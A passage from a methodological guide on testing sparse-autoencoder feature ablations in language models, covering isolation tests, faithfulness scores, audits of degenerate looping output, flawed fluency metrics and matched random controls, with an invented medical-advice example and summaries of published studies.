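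They also tried swapping activations between two matched prompts, which changes only what differs between the pair. This made good scores easier to get, but the circuits left out important steps. In one task, the model had to track whether a variable was a set or a string. Both prompts used the same variable name, so swapping could not detect the part of the circuit that copies the name. A researcher who swaps activations between two medical questions would likewise miss any feature that is equally active in both.

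### Choosing positions and layers

The researcher can ablate features at every position or only at the tokens the model generates. If the researcher ablates only at generated tokens, later layers can still use attention to read the question from intact positions. The text will probably be more fluent, but the claim is again narrower, because it covers only which features are sufficient while the model writes, given everything it has already computed about the question.

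It often makes sense to leave the first token unablated, because ablating it can break the attention sink. Leaving it intact has little downside. In these models, a position can only use information from itself and earlier positions, so the vector at the first token depends on that token alone. If every prompt begins with the same marker, this vector is the same for every question and cannot carry the answer to any of them. This reasoning does not apply to a sink at a later full stop, where the vector may contain information about the preceding sentence.

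Mean ablation still needs this exception if the researcher averages over all positions. An entry that is 2,600 at the first token and about 0 elsewhere has a mean of only about 2.6 over a 1,000-token text, so replacing the first-token value with the mean is almost the same as setting it to zero. Averaging over first tokens alone would preserve the large value.

Sparing the first token can also introduce a bug. Most software saves time by storing its results for earlier positions and processing only the newest token at each step. Code that skips the first position of its input will then skip every generated token, because each one arrives as an input of length one. With a prompt of 60 tokens and an answer of 200, the model processes 259 positions, because the last generated token is not fed back in. An ablation that spares only the first token should change 258 of them. If a counter in the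 code shows 59, the ablation covered only the prompt.

A hypothesis about features at one layer calls for ablation at that layer. With an SAE on an MLP output, an isolation test removes most of what that MLP adds and leaves the rest of the residual stream in place. This disrupts the model less than an isolation test on the residual stream, but it tests only which of that MLP's contributions the behaviour needs.

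Marks and colleagues made another exception and measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, so their circuits did not need to include the earlier layers. They found that components in the earliest layers mostly deal with specific words, and the words in their test sentences differed from those they had used to find the circuits.

Ablating at every layer can avoid breaking a model if it removes little from each. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied models that give up a correct answer when a user objects. They removed a single direction from Qwen2.5-7B's residual stream at three points in every layer. The share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones fell from 17.8% to 13.0%. The share of responses that committed to no answer, which would have risen if the model had become incoherent or evasive,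 fell from 2.0% to 1.5%. An isolation test removes far more than one direction, so this result is weak evidence about how many layers such a test can cover.

### Measuring the size of the intervention

The percentage of the dictionary that a researcher ablates can be misleading. With 16,384 features and 100 active per token, ablating a random 1% of the dictionary removes about one active feature from an average token, and ablating a random 90% removes about ninety. At 1%, about 37% of tokens lose no active features, since the chance of missing all 100 is about 0.99¹⁰⁰.

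A hundred dense (frequently active) features make up only 0.6% of the dictionary, but ablating them removes as many active features per token as ablating more than 1,600 randomly chosen ones.

| Ablated set | Share of dictionary | Active features removed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Random 1% | 1% | About 1 |
| 100 dense features | 0.6% | More than 10 |
| Random 10% | 10% | About 10 |
| Random 90% | 90% | About 90 |
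| All but the twelve | 99.9% | Nearly 100 |

For the same reason, the researcher should count active features on the test text. The 4,000 features related to medicine and caution are about 24% of the dictionary, so a random set of that size would include about 24 of the 100 features active on each token. But she chose these features for their link to medicine, so on medical answers they may well include most of the 100. The removal test would then be nearly as drastic as the isolation test, although it leaves three quarters of the dictionary in place.

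Counting treats strong and weak features alike, so it helps to measure the change in the vector as well:

relative change = ‖x − x′‖ / ‖x‖

In the earlier worked example, the ablation removed a part of length 20 from a vector of length 21.0, a relative change of 0.95. The researcher has to compute the relative change from the whole difference vector, not by adding activations, because feature directions overlap. If two contributions have lengths 3 and 4, removing both changes the vector by 7 when they point the same way, by 5 when they are perpendicular and by 1 when they point in opposite directions.

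She should compute the ratio at each position and then average the ratios, because the first token's vector can be long enough to dominate a total. Suppose 99 vectors of length 100 each lose 95% of their length, while a first-token vector of length 2,600 is unchanged. The average of the ratios is 0.94, but dividing the total change by the total length gives 0.75.

A large relative change makes damage likely, but a small one does not rule it out. In the massive-activation experiments, zeroing four activations ruined LLaMA2-7B. The relative change describes only the input to the later layers, so a researcher still needs to test the model's output, including after ablating random feature sets of the same size.

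### Running the intact model through the same code

Researchers edit activations with hooks, which are small functions that run whenever the model reaches a chosen layer. Many use special software for this and generate their baseline text with a faster program. The two programs can produce different text even with identical weights and no ablation.

Aamir and Bin Adil found a large difference of this kind. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B with greedy decoding through hooked software, 13% of responses became repetitive, according to a test for repeated five-word sequences. With the same weights, the usual engine produced repetitive text in under 1% of responses. They saw no such effect in Qwen2.5-7B, so each model needs its own check.

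The loops were equally common with and without Aamir and Bin Adil's ablation, at 94 responses in each condition. Both conditions ran through the hooked software, so the difference between them was not biased. If they had taken their baseline from the usual engine, they might have blamed the ablation for a 13% rate of looping that it did not cause. The problem still limits their result for Llama, because the model behaved differently in the ablation experiment than in their main measurements.

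They did not trace the loops to a specific cause. In general, two programs may round numbers differently or add them in a different order. If two tokens have almost the same probability, a tiny difference can change which one greedy decoding picks, and every later step then starts from a different text. When they changed only the numerical precision in their tests, from 32-bit to two common 16-bit formats, about one response in ten received a different label.

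A researcher can check whether the hook itself causes repetition by leaving it in place and ablating an empty set of features. If the hook subtracts the ablated features from the original activation, the output should match the unhooked model's, or at least loop no more often. If the hook replaces the activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the same run shows the damage from the reconstruction alone. The intact and ablated models should use the same precision, decoding rule and length limit.

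In the invented case, software alone could not explain the result, because a 13% rate would produce six or seven loops among fifty answers, and all fifty looped. The software matters much more after a mild ablation. If 13% of the answers loop after the researcher removes a hundred features, the software may have caused all of those loops.

### Scoring the isolation test

Circuit studies pair faithfulness, the score of an isolated circuit C, with completeness, which puts the rest of the model into the same formula:

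completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here M∖C is the full model with the circuit ablated, and the other symbols are as before. (The name is unhelpful, since a *low* completeness score is the good one.)

Faithfulness and completeness reveal different mistakes. A circuit that includes only one of the two components of an OR gate scores 1 on both. A circuit that includes only one of the two components of an AND gate scores 0 on both, and a researcher who reported only completeness would mistake this for a success. The size of the circuit matters even when both scores are reported, because the whole model always has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

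Subtracting m(∅) removes any advantage that the fully ablated model already has. Suppose every test sentence calls for "are". The intact model scores "are" above "is" by 4, the isolated circuit by 3, and the fully ablated model by 2, because the ablated model gives "are" the higher score in any sentence. The circuit would seem to explain 3/4 of the behaviour without the correction, but the corrected result is (3 − 2)/(4 − 2), or 1/2.

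The fully ablated model has to use the same replacement values, positions and treatment of the error term e as the isolation test. If the researcher keeps e in the isolation test but drops it from the baseline, the faithfulness ratio for the twelve features will include e's contribution. The ratio also becomes unstable when m(M) and m(∅) are close. If they differ by 0.1, an error of 0.05 in m(C) changes the ratio by 0.5.

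#### Results from circuit studies

Isolation tests can succeed with very few components. In the verb-form experiments of Marks and colleagues, fewer than 100 nodes, each a feature or an error term at one position, accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the features' advantage, because a single error term is a whole vector and can carry much more information than one neuron. A circuit can also be easy to read and still explain little of the model's performance. For a detailed case study, the researchers kept only the 86 most important nodes, and the resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.21.

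*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports near-perfect scores with about 200 MLP neurons on the same kind of task in the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. That test ablated other MLP neurons and left the attention layers working. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies both scores to SAE features in GPT-2 small on a task with two labels, grammatical and ungrammatical.

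The most literal success comes from Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, who trained models with most of their weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. The researchers then wrote 20 tasks in which the model had to choose between two continuations of Python code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right token. They set every node outside the circuit to its mean over the training data.

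One of these circuits, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, decides whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It performs the task almost perfectly with all other nodes frozen. Removing these circuits while leaving the rest of the network intact severely impaired performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient. On average, they were about 16 times smaller than the circuits in ordinary models that predicted the training data equally well.

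Gao and colleagues trained their models in a way that encourages separate circuits. The model in the invented case is an ordinary language model without such training, so the conditions are much less favourable. After removing the other nodes, Gao and colleagues also fitted a scale and a shift to the final scores, because the isolated circuits were often badly calibrated. They note that it is unclear whether this adjustment is justified in general. The need for this adjustment suggests that even a successful isolation can distort a model's probabilities while the model still makes the right choice.

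#### Why one correct token does not promise fluent text

Most of these studies measure a choice between two tokens, and a model can rank those two correctly while giving a third token a higher probability than either. Suppose the intact model gives "is" a probability of 0.30 and "are" 0.01. After the ablation, "is" has 0.003, "are" has 0.0001 and "the" has 0.60. The model still makes "is" thirty times as likely as "are", so the difference in their logits is unchanged and faithfulness is 1, even though greedy decoding now produces "the".

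The tests also have the model predict only one token after a well-formed text, while in free generation mistakes build up. Even if mistakes were independent and each token had a 99% chance of being acceptable, only about 13% of 200-token answers would contain no mistakes. At 95%, only about one answer in 28,000 would contain none. Real text can contain some odd words and still be acceptable, but a damaged model may not recover from them.

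In the weight-sparse models, the twelve-node circuit for closing quotation marks could pass the published test but fail a test based on reading its output. Besides the usual layers, these models contain a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token according to the current one. The researchers could not remove this table as a node, so it presumably remains active in every isolated circuit. The quotation-mark circuit contains little else that could write a program, so if it had to generate text, it would probably depend heavily on the table. Greedy decoding from such a table ends in a loop.

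Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested their method only on single-token predictions and list free-form text generation as an open direction. High faithfulness in these studies therefore does not imply that an isolation test on whole answers should work, and features that produce a looping answer might still pass a one-token test.

The researcher can bring her test closer to the published ones by taking medical answers the intact model wrote, cutting each one just before the advice, and giving the shortened text to the ablated model. She then compares the probability of "See a doctor" with that of another sentence that would fit there, such as "Drink plenty of water". She calculates each sentence's probability by multiplying its token probabilities. To avoid favouring the shorter sentence, she can use the same pair throughout and subtract the fully ablated model's score.

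If keeping the twelve features restores much of the intact model's preference for the advice, they contribute to that preference even though the ablated model cannot write an answer. If keeping them restores none of it, the hypothesis has failed a test that did not require fluent writing. Damage may still have hidden the effect, because later layers might need other features to use the twelve. She can check this by gradually keeping more of the other features, as measured by active features per token, and repeating the comparison at each step.

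## Reading the raw outputs

Comparing the probabilities of two prewritten sentences works even when the ablated model cannot write, but it does not measure the behaviour in the model's own answers. To draw conclusions from those answers, the researcher has to read them. In a raw-output audit, someone reads and classifies the generated text instead of relying on a summary score. This would have shown her within minutes that all fifty answers were loops.

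### How to run an audit

An audit covers every arm of the experiment, meaning each condition under which the model ran, such as intact, with the target features ablated, or with randomly chosen features ablated.

1. Save every generation from every arm before filtering or trimming anything. Record the prompt, the random seed, the decoding settings and whether the model stopped by itself or reached the token limit.
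2. Remove the arm labels and shuffle the texts, so that the reader does not know which arm a text came from.
3. Sort each text into one of four classes: fluent with the behaviour, fluent without it, degenerate, or unscorable.
4. Have a second reader classify a sample, and settle the rules for borderline cases before anyone restores the labels.
5. Report all four counts for every arm.

Text is degenerate if it loops, is nearly empty or is unreadable. It is unscorable if, for some other reason, the reader cannot tell whether it shows the behaviour. In the invented case, the advice comes at the end of an answer, so a fluent answer is unscorable if the 200-token limit cuts it off before the advice. The reader should check for degeneration before looking for the behaviour, so that an answer that repeats "see a doctor" fifty times counts as degenerate even though it contains the advice.

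Hiding the labels matters most for borderline texts, such as an answer that repeats one sentence twice or vaguely suggests "asking someone qualified". A reader who knows which arm a text came from and hopes the hypothesis is right may count that suggestion as advice in the intact arm but not in the ablated one. If all the texts in an arm loop, the reader will guess their source even without labels. Including arms with random ablations makes the source harder to guess, because their texts can loop too.

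The table shows invented audits of the removal test on 4,000 features, with the actual result and a result that would have supported the account.

| Arm | Fluent with advice | Fluent without advice | Degenerate | Unscorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 46 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4,000 features removed, actual result | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 4,000 features removed, supportive result | 0 | 47 | 2 | 1 |

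The script gives "46 → 0" for both removal results, and only the four counts tell them apart.

Fifty outputs per arm are easy to read in full. With thousands, the researcher can read a random sample and apply an automatic rule to the rest. The sample may miss rare degenerate outputs. If 3% of the outputs are degenerate, a random sample of 100 has about a 5% chance of containing none.

### Measuring repetition

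A common automatic measure of looping is seq-rep-4, the share of four-word sequences (4-grams) that repeat an earlier one:

seq-rep-4 = 1 − (number of unique 4-grams / number of all 4-grams)

The text "of the patient of the patient of the patient of the patient" has twelve words and nine 4-grams. Only three are unique: "of the patient of", "the patient of the" and "patient of the patient". The score is 1 − 3/9, or about 0.67. A text with no repeated 4-gram scores 0, and the score approaches 1 as a loop continues. If a text of n words only repeats a phrase of c words, the score is 1 − c/(n − 3), as long as c ≤ n − 3. At 200 words, the patient loop scores 0.98.

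The score depends on length. "Of the patient of the patient" has only three 4-grams, all different, so it scores 0. A text of three words or fewer has no 4-grams, so the researcher needs a separate rule for it.

A threshold can also miss a loop that starts late. Suppose an answer has fifty fluent words followed by fifty words of a five-word loop. About 55 of its 97 4-grams are unique, so its repetition score is only 0.43. If the researcher flags texts at 0.6, this answer counts as fluent although half of it is a loop. Recording the word at which the loop starts avoids this problem, and trying several thresholds shows how much the counts depend on the threshold chosen.

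An answer can have a high repetition score for a harmless reason, such as listing the same instruction for several medicines. Word salad is broken text, but it usually scores close to 0 because randomly chosen words rarely form the same 4-gram twice.

Repetition rates from studies with different rules are not comparable. Kwon and Zou's rule requires five consecutive copies of a phrase. It misses a 30-word sentence repeated throughout a 100-word text, because the sentence fits only about three times, but the text's seq-rep-4 is 0.69. The rule flags a 3,000-word text that ends in 200 words of a short loop, because the loop makes up more than 5% of the text, but that text's seq-rep-4 is only about 0.06.

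### Why perplexity rates loops as good text

Some researchers check fluency by running the generated text through a separate language model and computing its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pₜ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pₜ is the probability the scoring model gives to token t. A low value is supposed to indicate fluent text. The massive-activation experiments used perplexity differently, to measure how well an ablated model predicted text written by people.

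Loops get low perplexities because the scoring model can predict each repetition from the earlier ones. If it gives the first six tokens of a 200-token loop a probability of 0.02 each and the other 194 a probability of 0.95 each, the perplexity is about 1.2. A fluent answer might have a perplexity of 10, so the loop would score as much better text.

*Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured how repetition affects perplexity in 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles, using GPT-2 Large as the scoring model. Repeating the last ten tokens of each passage twelve times lowered the average perplexity from 412 to 4.8. A few extreme passages probably inflated the original average, but perplexity did not rise in any passage. Part of the fall may come from length, since the paper also found that longer texts tend to have lower perplexity.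 The researcher still can't rely on perplexity, because loops usually run to the token limit, so their length can lower it too.

Perplexity is still a customary measure of text quality. *Look It Up* (2026), a paper on watermarking, includes it only for that reason, cites the same problem with short texts, and adds measures that it considers more reliable. In an ablation experiment, a fixed upper limit on perplexity would probably exclude word salad but not loops.

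### How keyword rules and automatic judges fail

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues amplified features for topics such as yoga and generated 30 tokens from each open-ended prompt. They counted an intervention as successful if the topic word appeared in the output. At the highest strengths, all their methods produced repetition. One SAE output counted as a success under this rule because it mentioned "yoga" once, even though it then kept repeating "is a sequence that".

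They also had a language model rate each output's coherence, and its ratings were lenient for some loops. The "sequence" loop and a steering-vector output that ended by repeating the word "initially" over and over both received a 5. A readable passage about a scientist and meditation, produced by steering at a lower strength, received the same rating. A loop of the word "yoga" received a 3.

This judge had passed a sensible validation, in which people rated 100 outputs per model without knowing its scores. The correlation between their ratings and the judge's ranged from 0.71 to 0.94. But a judge that correlates well with people over a mixed set of texts can still rate one kind of text badly, so the researcher should check it on known loops before relying on it.

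The score also depends on the judge's instructions. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tells the judge to ignore grammar, coherence and fluency when deciding whether a concept is present. This makes sense alongside other measures of text quality, but if a researcher used the score alone, fifty repetitions of "see a doctor" could get the top score for medical advice. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls the judge separately for concept and quality, and its quality scale gives severe repetition the lowest score.

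*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) also scores concept and coherence separately, but mostly reports a single number that combines them, so that degenerate text cannot score well just by mentioning the concept. This suits a study that tries to add a concept to a model's output. A removal test needs the two scores separately, because the combined score could fall either when the advice disappears or when the writing breaks down. The study's researchers also checked several hundred of the judge's ratings by hand, which would be a good precaution in a removal test too.

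### A published example

Liu and colleagues' study of storytelling shows how to report degenerate output alongside ablation results. They wanted to know whether certain SAE features make a model's text more like a story. They defined a text's narrativity as the average of three ratings from 1 to 5, for how much it centres on a character, follows a sequence of events and builds a world a reader can imagine.

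To find the features, the researchers used 13,530 short texts from 18 genres, including fairy tales, memoirs and legal contracts. Three language models rated each text's narrativity. For every feature at every layer, the researchers averaged its activation over each text and computed the rank correlation between these averages and the narrativity ratings. They kept features with a correlation of at least 0.5, which left 2,529 features in Gemma-2-2B (0.6% of the total) and 1,211 in Llama-3.1-8B (0.1%).

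They then ablated these features by subtracting them from the residual stream at every layer, which left the error terms in place. They skipped only the first token, to protect the attention sink.

Each model answered 900 prompts, which asked for a story and an explanation about each of 90 topics, in five wordings. Answers had at most 128 tokens. As a control, the researchers repeated the experiment with ten random feature sets of the same size. They flagged an output as degenerate if it had at most two words or a seq-rep-4 of at least 0.6, and reported the rate of degenerate outputs for each condition.

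| Model | Unablated | Random ablation (median of ten sets) | Targeted ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.1% | 6.7% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 7.0% | 14.1% |

Removing well under 1% of the features therefore made degenerate output six times as common in Gemma. Random ablation accounts for a good part of that increase, but caused no increase in Llama. A little over half of Llama's 14.1% occurred without any ablation, so the intact model needs an audit too.

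#### Did the loops cause the result?

Targeted ablation lowered the rating for characters by 1.86 points in Gemma, compared with 0.36 for random ablation. In Llama, the drops were 1.53 and 0.06 points, respectively. The other two ratings fell less under targeted ablation, but still much more than under random ablation.

Degenerate text could have contributed to this, because it often gets low narrativity ratings. When the researchers removed only the features most closely linked to characters, Llama responded to a request for a story about metamorphosis by repeating that transformation is a process of change. When they removed those most closely linked to events, it announced a story on the same topic and stopped almost at once. Both outputs received the lowest rating on all three scales. The automatic rule would not flag the second output, because it isn't repetitive and has at least three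 words, but a human reader would.

The flagged outputs can explain only part of the fall in average rating. In Gemma, 114 of the 900 outputs (12.7%) were flagged. A rating can fall by at most 4 points, from 5 to 1, so these outputs can lower the average by at most 114 × 4 / 900, or about 0.51 points. The same limit in Llama is about 0.56. Both are well below the measured falls of 1.86 and 1.53.

Liu and colleagues tested this by removing every prompt that produced degenerate output either before or after ablation, which left 770 of the 900 prompts for Gemma and 713 for Llama. The effects of the targeted ablation changed by at most 0.11 points and remained larger than those of every random set. The comparison also held for repetition thresholds between 0.4 and 0.8.

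They gave the minimum rating of 1 to 22 outputs that the judges could not score, mostly near-empty text or junk. All 22 came from Gemma, 21 of them under the targeted ablation, so this choice favoured the hypothesis. It could hardly have mattered, since even changing each of those 21 ratings by 4 points would move the average by only 0.09.

Asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, the unablated Llama described a rider who hit a pothole and fell off. With the character-related features removed, it wrote a fluent general explanation of how to repair a bicycle. A removal test needs outputs like this, which are fluent but lack the behaviour, for its result to be meaningful.

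#### Did the ablation damage unrelated abilities?

Liu and colleagues also tested the models on multiple-choice benchmarks, which are scored by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers, so the models don't have to generate free text. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Task | Gemma, targeted | Gemma, random | Llama, targeted | Llama, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
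| Choosing the ending of an English story | −11.6 | −2.6 | −7.1 | −0.7 |
| Answering questions about a personal narrative | −6.2 | −3.4 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Answering elementary science questions | −0.5 | −3.1 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

The targeted ablation did more harm than random ablation on the two narrative tasks, while science accuracy barely changed. General damage would probably lower scores on all three tasks. The pattern is not entirely consistent, because the extra harm to story endings extended to Russian, Chinese and Hindi in Gemma but not in Llama.

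The random sets matched the target in the number of features but not in their activity, so ablating them probably removed less from the model. The selection favoured features that are active in many texts, because a feature that is at zero in nearly all texts has too many tied values and can hardly reach a rank correlation of 0.5. Some of the selected features respond to punctuation and the ends of sentences, which occur in almost any text. Most features in a random set are rarely active.

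This weakens the comparison of degenerate output. In Gemma, the rate was 12.7% under the targeted ablation and 6.7% under the random ones. The difference may mean that narrative features are especially important for fluent writing, or simply that the targeted ablation removed more active features. This objection applies less to the benchmarks, because removing more active features should have harmed the science answers too, and in Gemma the targeted ablation harmed them less than the random ones did. Controls matched for activity would distinguish the two explanations more directly.

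### What happens when researchers discard bad outputs

Discarding the degenerate outputs limits the score to the questions that got readable answers. Suppose 70 of 100 outputs are degenerate and 15 of the other 30 give the advice. The score is then 50%, which may not be the rate for all 100 questions.

If the model had written the 70 degenerate answers fluently, anywhere from none to all of them could have contained the advice, so the rate could be anywhere from 15% (15/100) to 85% (85/100). In general, if k of n outputs are readable and show the behaviour and d are degenerate, the rate lies between k/n and (k + d)/n. The width of this range is d/n, the share of degenerate outputs. If all fifty of fifty outputs are loops, the range is 0% to 100%.

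The 50% figure would be a fair estimate if degeneration were random, but it may well depend on the question. Suppose 30 of the questions are simple and 70 are about serious symptoms. The intact model gives the advice in 15 answers to the simple questions and 63 answers to the serious ones, a rate of 78%. The ablation makes every answer to a serious question loop and doesn't change the advice in the other answers. After discarding the loops, the researcher finds that the rate has fallen from 78% to 50% and concludes that the features matter, but the rate fell only because the serious questions were dropped from the comparison.

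She can avoid this error by dropping a question from both arms whenever she drops it from one, as Liu and colleagues did. The intact model's rate on the 30 simple questions is also 50%, so the apparent effect disappears. But the corrected comparison leaves out the 70 serious questions, where the advice matters most.

The same reasoning shows why discarding prompts did little harm in the narrative study. In Gemma, it removed 130 of the 900 prompts (14%). On the other 770, the rating for characters fell by at least 1.75 points, given that the effect changed by no more than 0.11. Even if fluent answers to the 130 missing prompts had shown no fall, the average over all 900 would still be about 1.5 points lower.

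Stricter filters make the remaining prompts less representative. Liu and colleagues also kept only the prompts that passed in every condition, including all ten random sets. At a repetition threshold of 0.4, this left 137 of Gemma's 900 prompts. The effect was as large as before, but that result alone would apply only to the 15% of prompts least likely to produce repetitive output after ablation.

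Trimming an output discards only part of it. Kwon and Zou cut each text where its loop began and analysed the part before it. That works for identifying a topic, which is usually clear from the opening, but it would not work for studying advice that normally comes at the end of an answer, because the loop may have replaced it. The researcher should therefore keep the untrimmed text even if she analyses a shorter version.

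### What the text cannot show

In the hypothetical isolation test, an audit would show that the researcher computed her score of zero on unreadable text. It would not show why the text became unreadable, because a damaged attention sink, the loss of dense features and a faulty hook can all produce the same repeated phrase. It also would not show whether the model has lost its medical knowledge, or whether the twelve features produce the advice.

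Repetition and loss of ability can occur separately. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) removed one layer at a time from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, tested each model on mathematical word problems, coding and summaries, and measured how repetitive its answers were. Removing a whole layer is a different intervention from ablating features, but both raise the question of what repetitive output indicates.

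Removing layer 24 from Mistral-7B sharply increased repetition without a matching fall in task performance. The model gave a valid answer first and then kept rambling. Labeling the whole output degenerate would have hidden a correct answer, which is another reason to record where the loop starts.

In Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing certain layers sharply reduced mathematics and coding performance while leaving the text largely intact. In one readable solution, a pruned model calculated how many eggs 32 chickens produce if each lays six a day. It multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364 instead of 192, then got the next multiplication wrong too. A reader who checked only for fluency would have missed the damage. In other cases, such as removing layer 2 from Qwen, repetition increased and performance fell.

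In *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), Goyal, Rathi and colleagues reported another case in which fluency and ability did not change together. They used SAE features to make GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B less toxic, subtracting a multiple of a toxicity-related direction at every token. A language-model judge scored the fluency of 250 outputs per setting. They avoided perplexity because their prompts, taken from a set meant to provoke toxic text, can have unusually high perplexity even without steering.

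In GPT-2 Small, nearly all outputs were incoherent at steering strengths of 1.5 and above, while setting the toxicity features to zero had only a moderate effect on fluency. Even at a strength of 2.5, average accuracy on seven benchmarks stayed roughly level, and the largest drop on any one benchmark was about 6%. Goyal and colleagues conclude that steering mainly made the model worse at choosing suitable tokens and did not remove its knowledge.

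The toxicity scores are as easy to misread as the missing medical advice. In GPT-2 Small, steering at one layer with strengths of 2.0 and 2.5 brought toxicity close to zero, but almost none of the text was coherent. Gibberish without swear words will usually get a low toxicity score, so this result does not show that the model had learned to write politely. The reduction in Gemma is more convincing because its text stayed about as fluent as before under nearly every setting.

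The evidence that ability survived the loss of fluency is weaker than it first appears. It comes only from GPT-2 Small, since Gemma mostly remained fluent. Liu and colleagues left GPT-2 Small out of their own benchmarks because its accuracy was close to chance even without ablation. The two studies used mostly different benchmarks, but they shared one set of science questions. A model that scores near chance has little accuracy to lose, so a stable score cannot show that its knowledge is intact. Detecting damage requires tasks on which the intact model does clearly better than chance.

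## Controls that measure general damage

When an ablation lowers benchmark scores, the harm could come from losing those particular features or from losing that much of the activation, regardless of which features were removed. To find out which, the researcher has to ablate other features for comparison and test abilities that should survive if her hypothesis is right.

### Matched random controls

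A matched random control repeats the ablation on random sets of features that resemble the target set. If ablating these sets reduces the behaviour as much as ablating the target set does, the effect isn't specific to the hypothesised features.

The result depends heavily on how the control features are chosen. Suppose a researcher ablates the twelve target features and, as a control, twelve others drawn at random from the whole dictionary. If 100 of the 16,384 features are active per token, the control set averages about 0.07 active features per token, so ablating it changes only about one token in fourteen. If the target set averages one active feature per token in medical answers, ablating it removes about fourteen times as many active features as the control does. The targeted ablation would then probably look more harmful even if the hypothesis were false.

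| Matched on | How to build the random sets | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Draw as many features as the target set has | Most of the drawn features may be inactive |
| Firing frequency | Pair each target feature with one that is active on a similar share of tokens | How strongly the features fire |
| Strength | Also require a similar average contribution when active | Whether the contributions add up or cancel |
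| Norm removed | Keep only sets whose relative change to the vector is close to the target's | What the features represent |

Strength here means the length of a feature's contribution, zⱼ‖dⱼ‖, because feature directions differ in length in some SAEs. The researcher should measure all these quantities on the test text.

Matching controls more closely on firing frequency leaves more features unmatched. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) ranked features by firing frequency and paired one group with controls of similar rank. Before matching, the groups' average frequencies differed by 0.72 standard deviations. Allowing a gap of 20 percentile points reduced the difference to 0.17 and kept 86% of the pairs. Allowing only 5 points reduced it to 0.03 but kept just 55%. If an ablation includes target features without matched controls, part of its effect has no control. The unmatched features are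 likely to include those that fire on most tokens, because few others fire so often, and these are also the features most likely to matter for fluency.

In a steering experiment, where the researcher adds a direction to the activations, it can be enough to match the random control features to the selected ones by number alone. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) steered models towards informal language with ten selected features. To check that the automatic judge wasn't mistaking damaged text for informal text, the study repeated the experiment with five random sets of ten from a dictionary of 131,072. Across the range of strengths, English formality fell from 0.62 to 0.17 with the selected features and stayed near 0.43 with the random ones. Steering adds its vector whether or not the features are active, and the study gave all the vectors a standard length. Ablating an inactive feature changes nothing,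 so the same sampling would have produced a very weak control in an ablation experiment.

#### Two studies with matched sets

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) matched their controls on number, firing frequency and average strength. They studied tasks that Gemma-2-2B has to learn from examples in the prompt. In one task, the prompt assigns a label to each of several pairs of words, such as the label "find" to the pair "produce" and "smell". The model then reads a string of words containing one of the pairs and has to give that pair's label. For each task, the researchers selected features that were active at the last token of at least 90% of the prompts, and they used a further rule to exclude features tied to particular prompts.

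They then set the selected features to zero at the last token of the prompt, keeping the error term, and compared the result with 20 control sets. The table shows accuracy for one of their three types of SAE, with the standard deviation across control sets. Accuracy before ablation was 100%, because they used only examples that the intact model answered correctly.

| Task | Features removed | Targeted ablation | Matched controls |
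|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% ± 1.1 |
| Finding the label for a word pair | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% ± 4.0 |
| Applying rules about invented words | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% ± 1.8 |
| Translating a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% ± 0.6 |

Removing the nine selected features cut accuracy on word pairs from 100% to 18.4%, while removing matched control sets left it at 93.6% on average. The targeted result was at least four standard deviations below the control average for every task and every type of SAE. Removing the controls also did some harm, and a comparison with only the intact model would have attributed that harm to the selected features.

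This is strong evidence that the selected features matter for these tasks, but it doesn't show much about looping, because the ablation covered only one position and the model had to produce only one token.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used matched sets in a study of longer answers, *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They steered Llama-3.3-70B towards an irrelevant topic while it answered a question. When they asked it how to calculate probabilities and steered it towards body positions, it wrote about standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again with a better answer. Such successful restarts occurred in 3.8% of responses.

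The researchers compared the model's activations on answers paired with the right and wrong questions, and found 26 features that responded differently. Setting these to zero lowered the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Doing the same to three random sets of features, matched on frequency and strength, gave 4.2% on the same prompts and random seeds. A general loss of ability would probably have made first attempts worse too, but their average score hardly changed, from 26.3 to 27.4 out of 100.

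Two details weaken the comparison. The researchers matched the sets on unsteered answers but ablated them during steered ones. The 26 features were 4.4 times as active in off-topic passages as in responses without a restart, so ablating them may have removed more than ablating their controls did. The researchers also generated all the text with a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely and can hide loops that an ablation would otherwise cause.

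#### How many random sets?

If the target set were just another draw from the same pool, each set would be equally likely to have the lowest score. The chance that the target ranks below all R random sets is therefore

p = 1/(R + 1)

With ten sets, as in the study of narrative features, the one-sided p can't fall below 1/11, or about 0.09, however large the gap. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 sets and reaching 0.01 takes 99. More questions per set make each score more precise but don't change this limit. The lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, with Hoang and colleagues' 20 sets, and 1/4 with McKenzie and colleagues' three.

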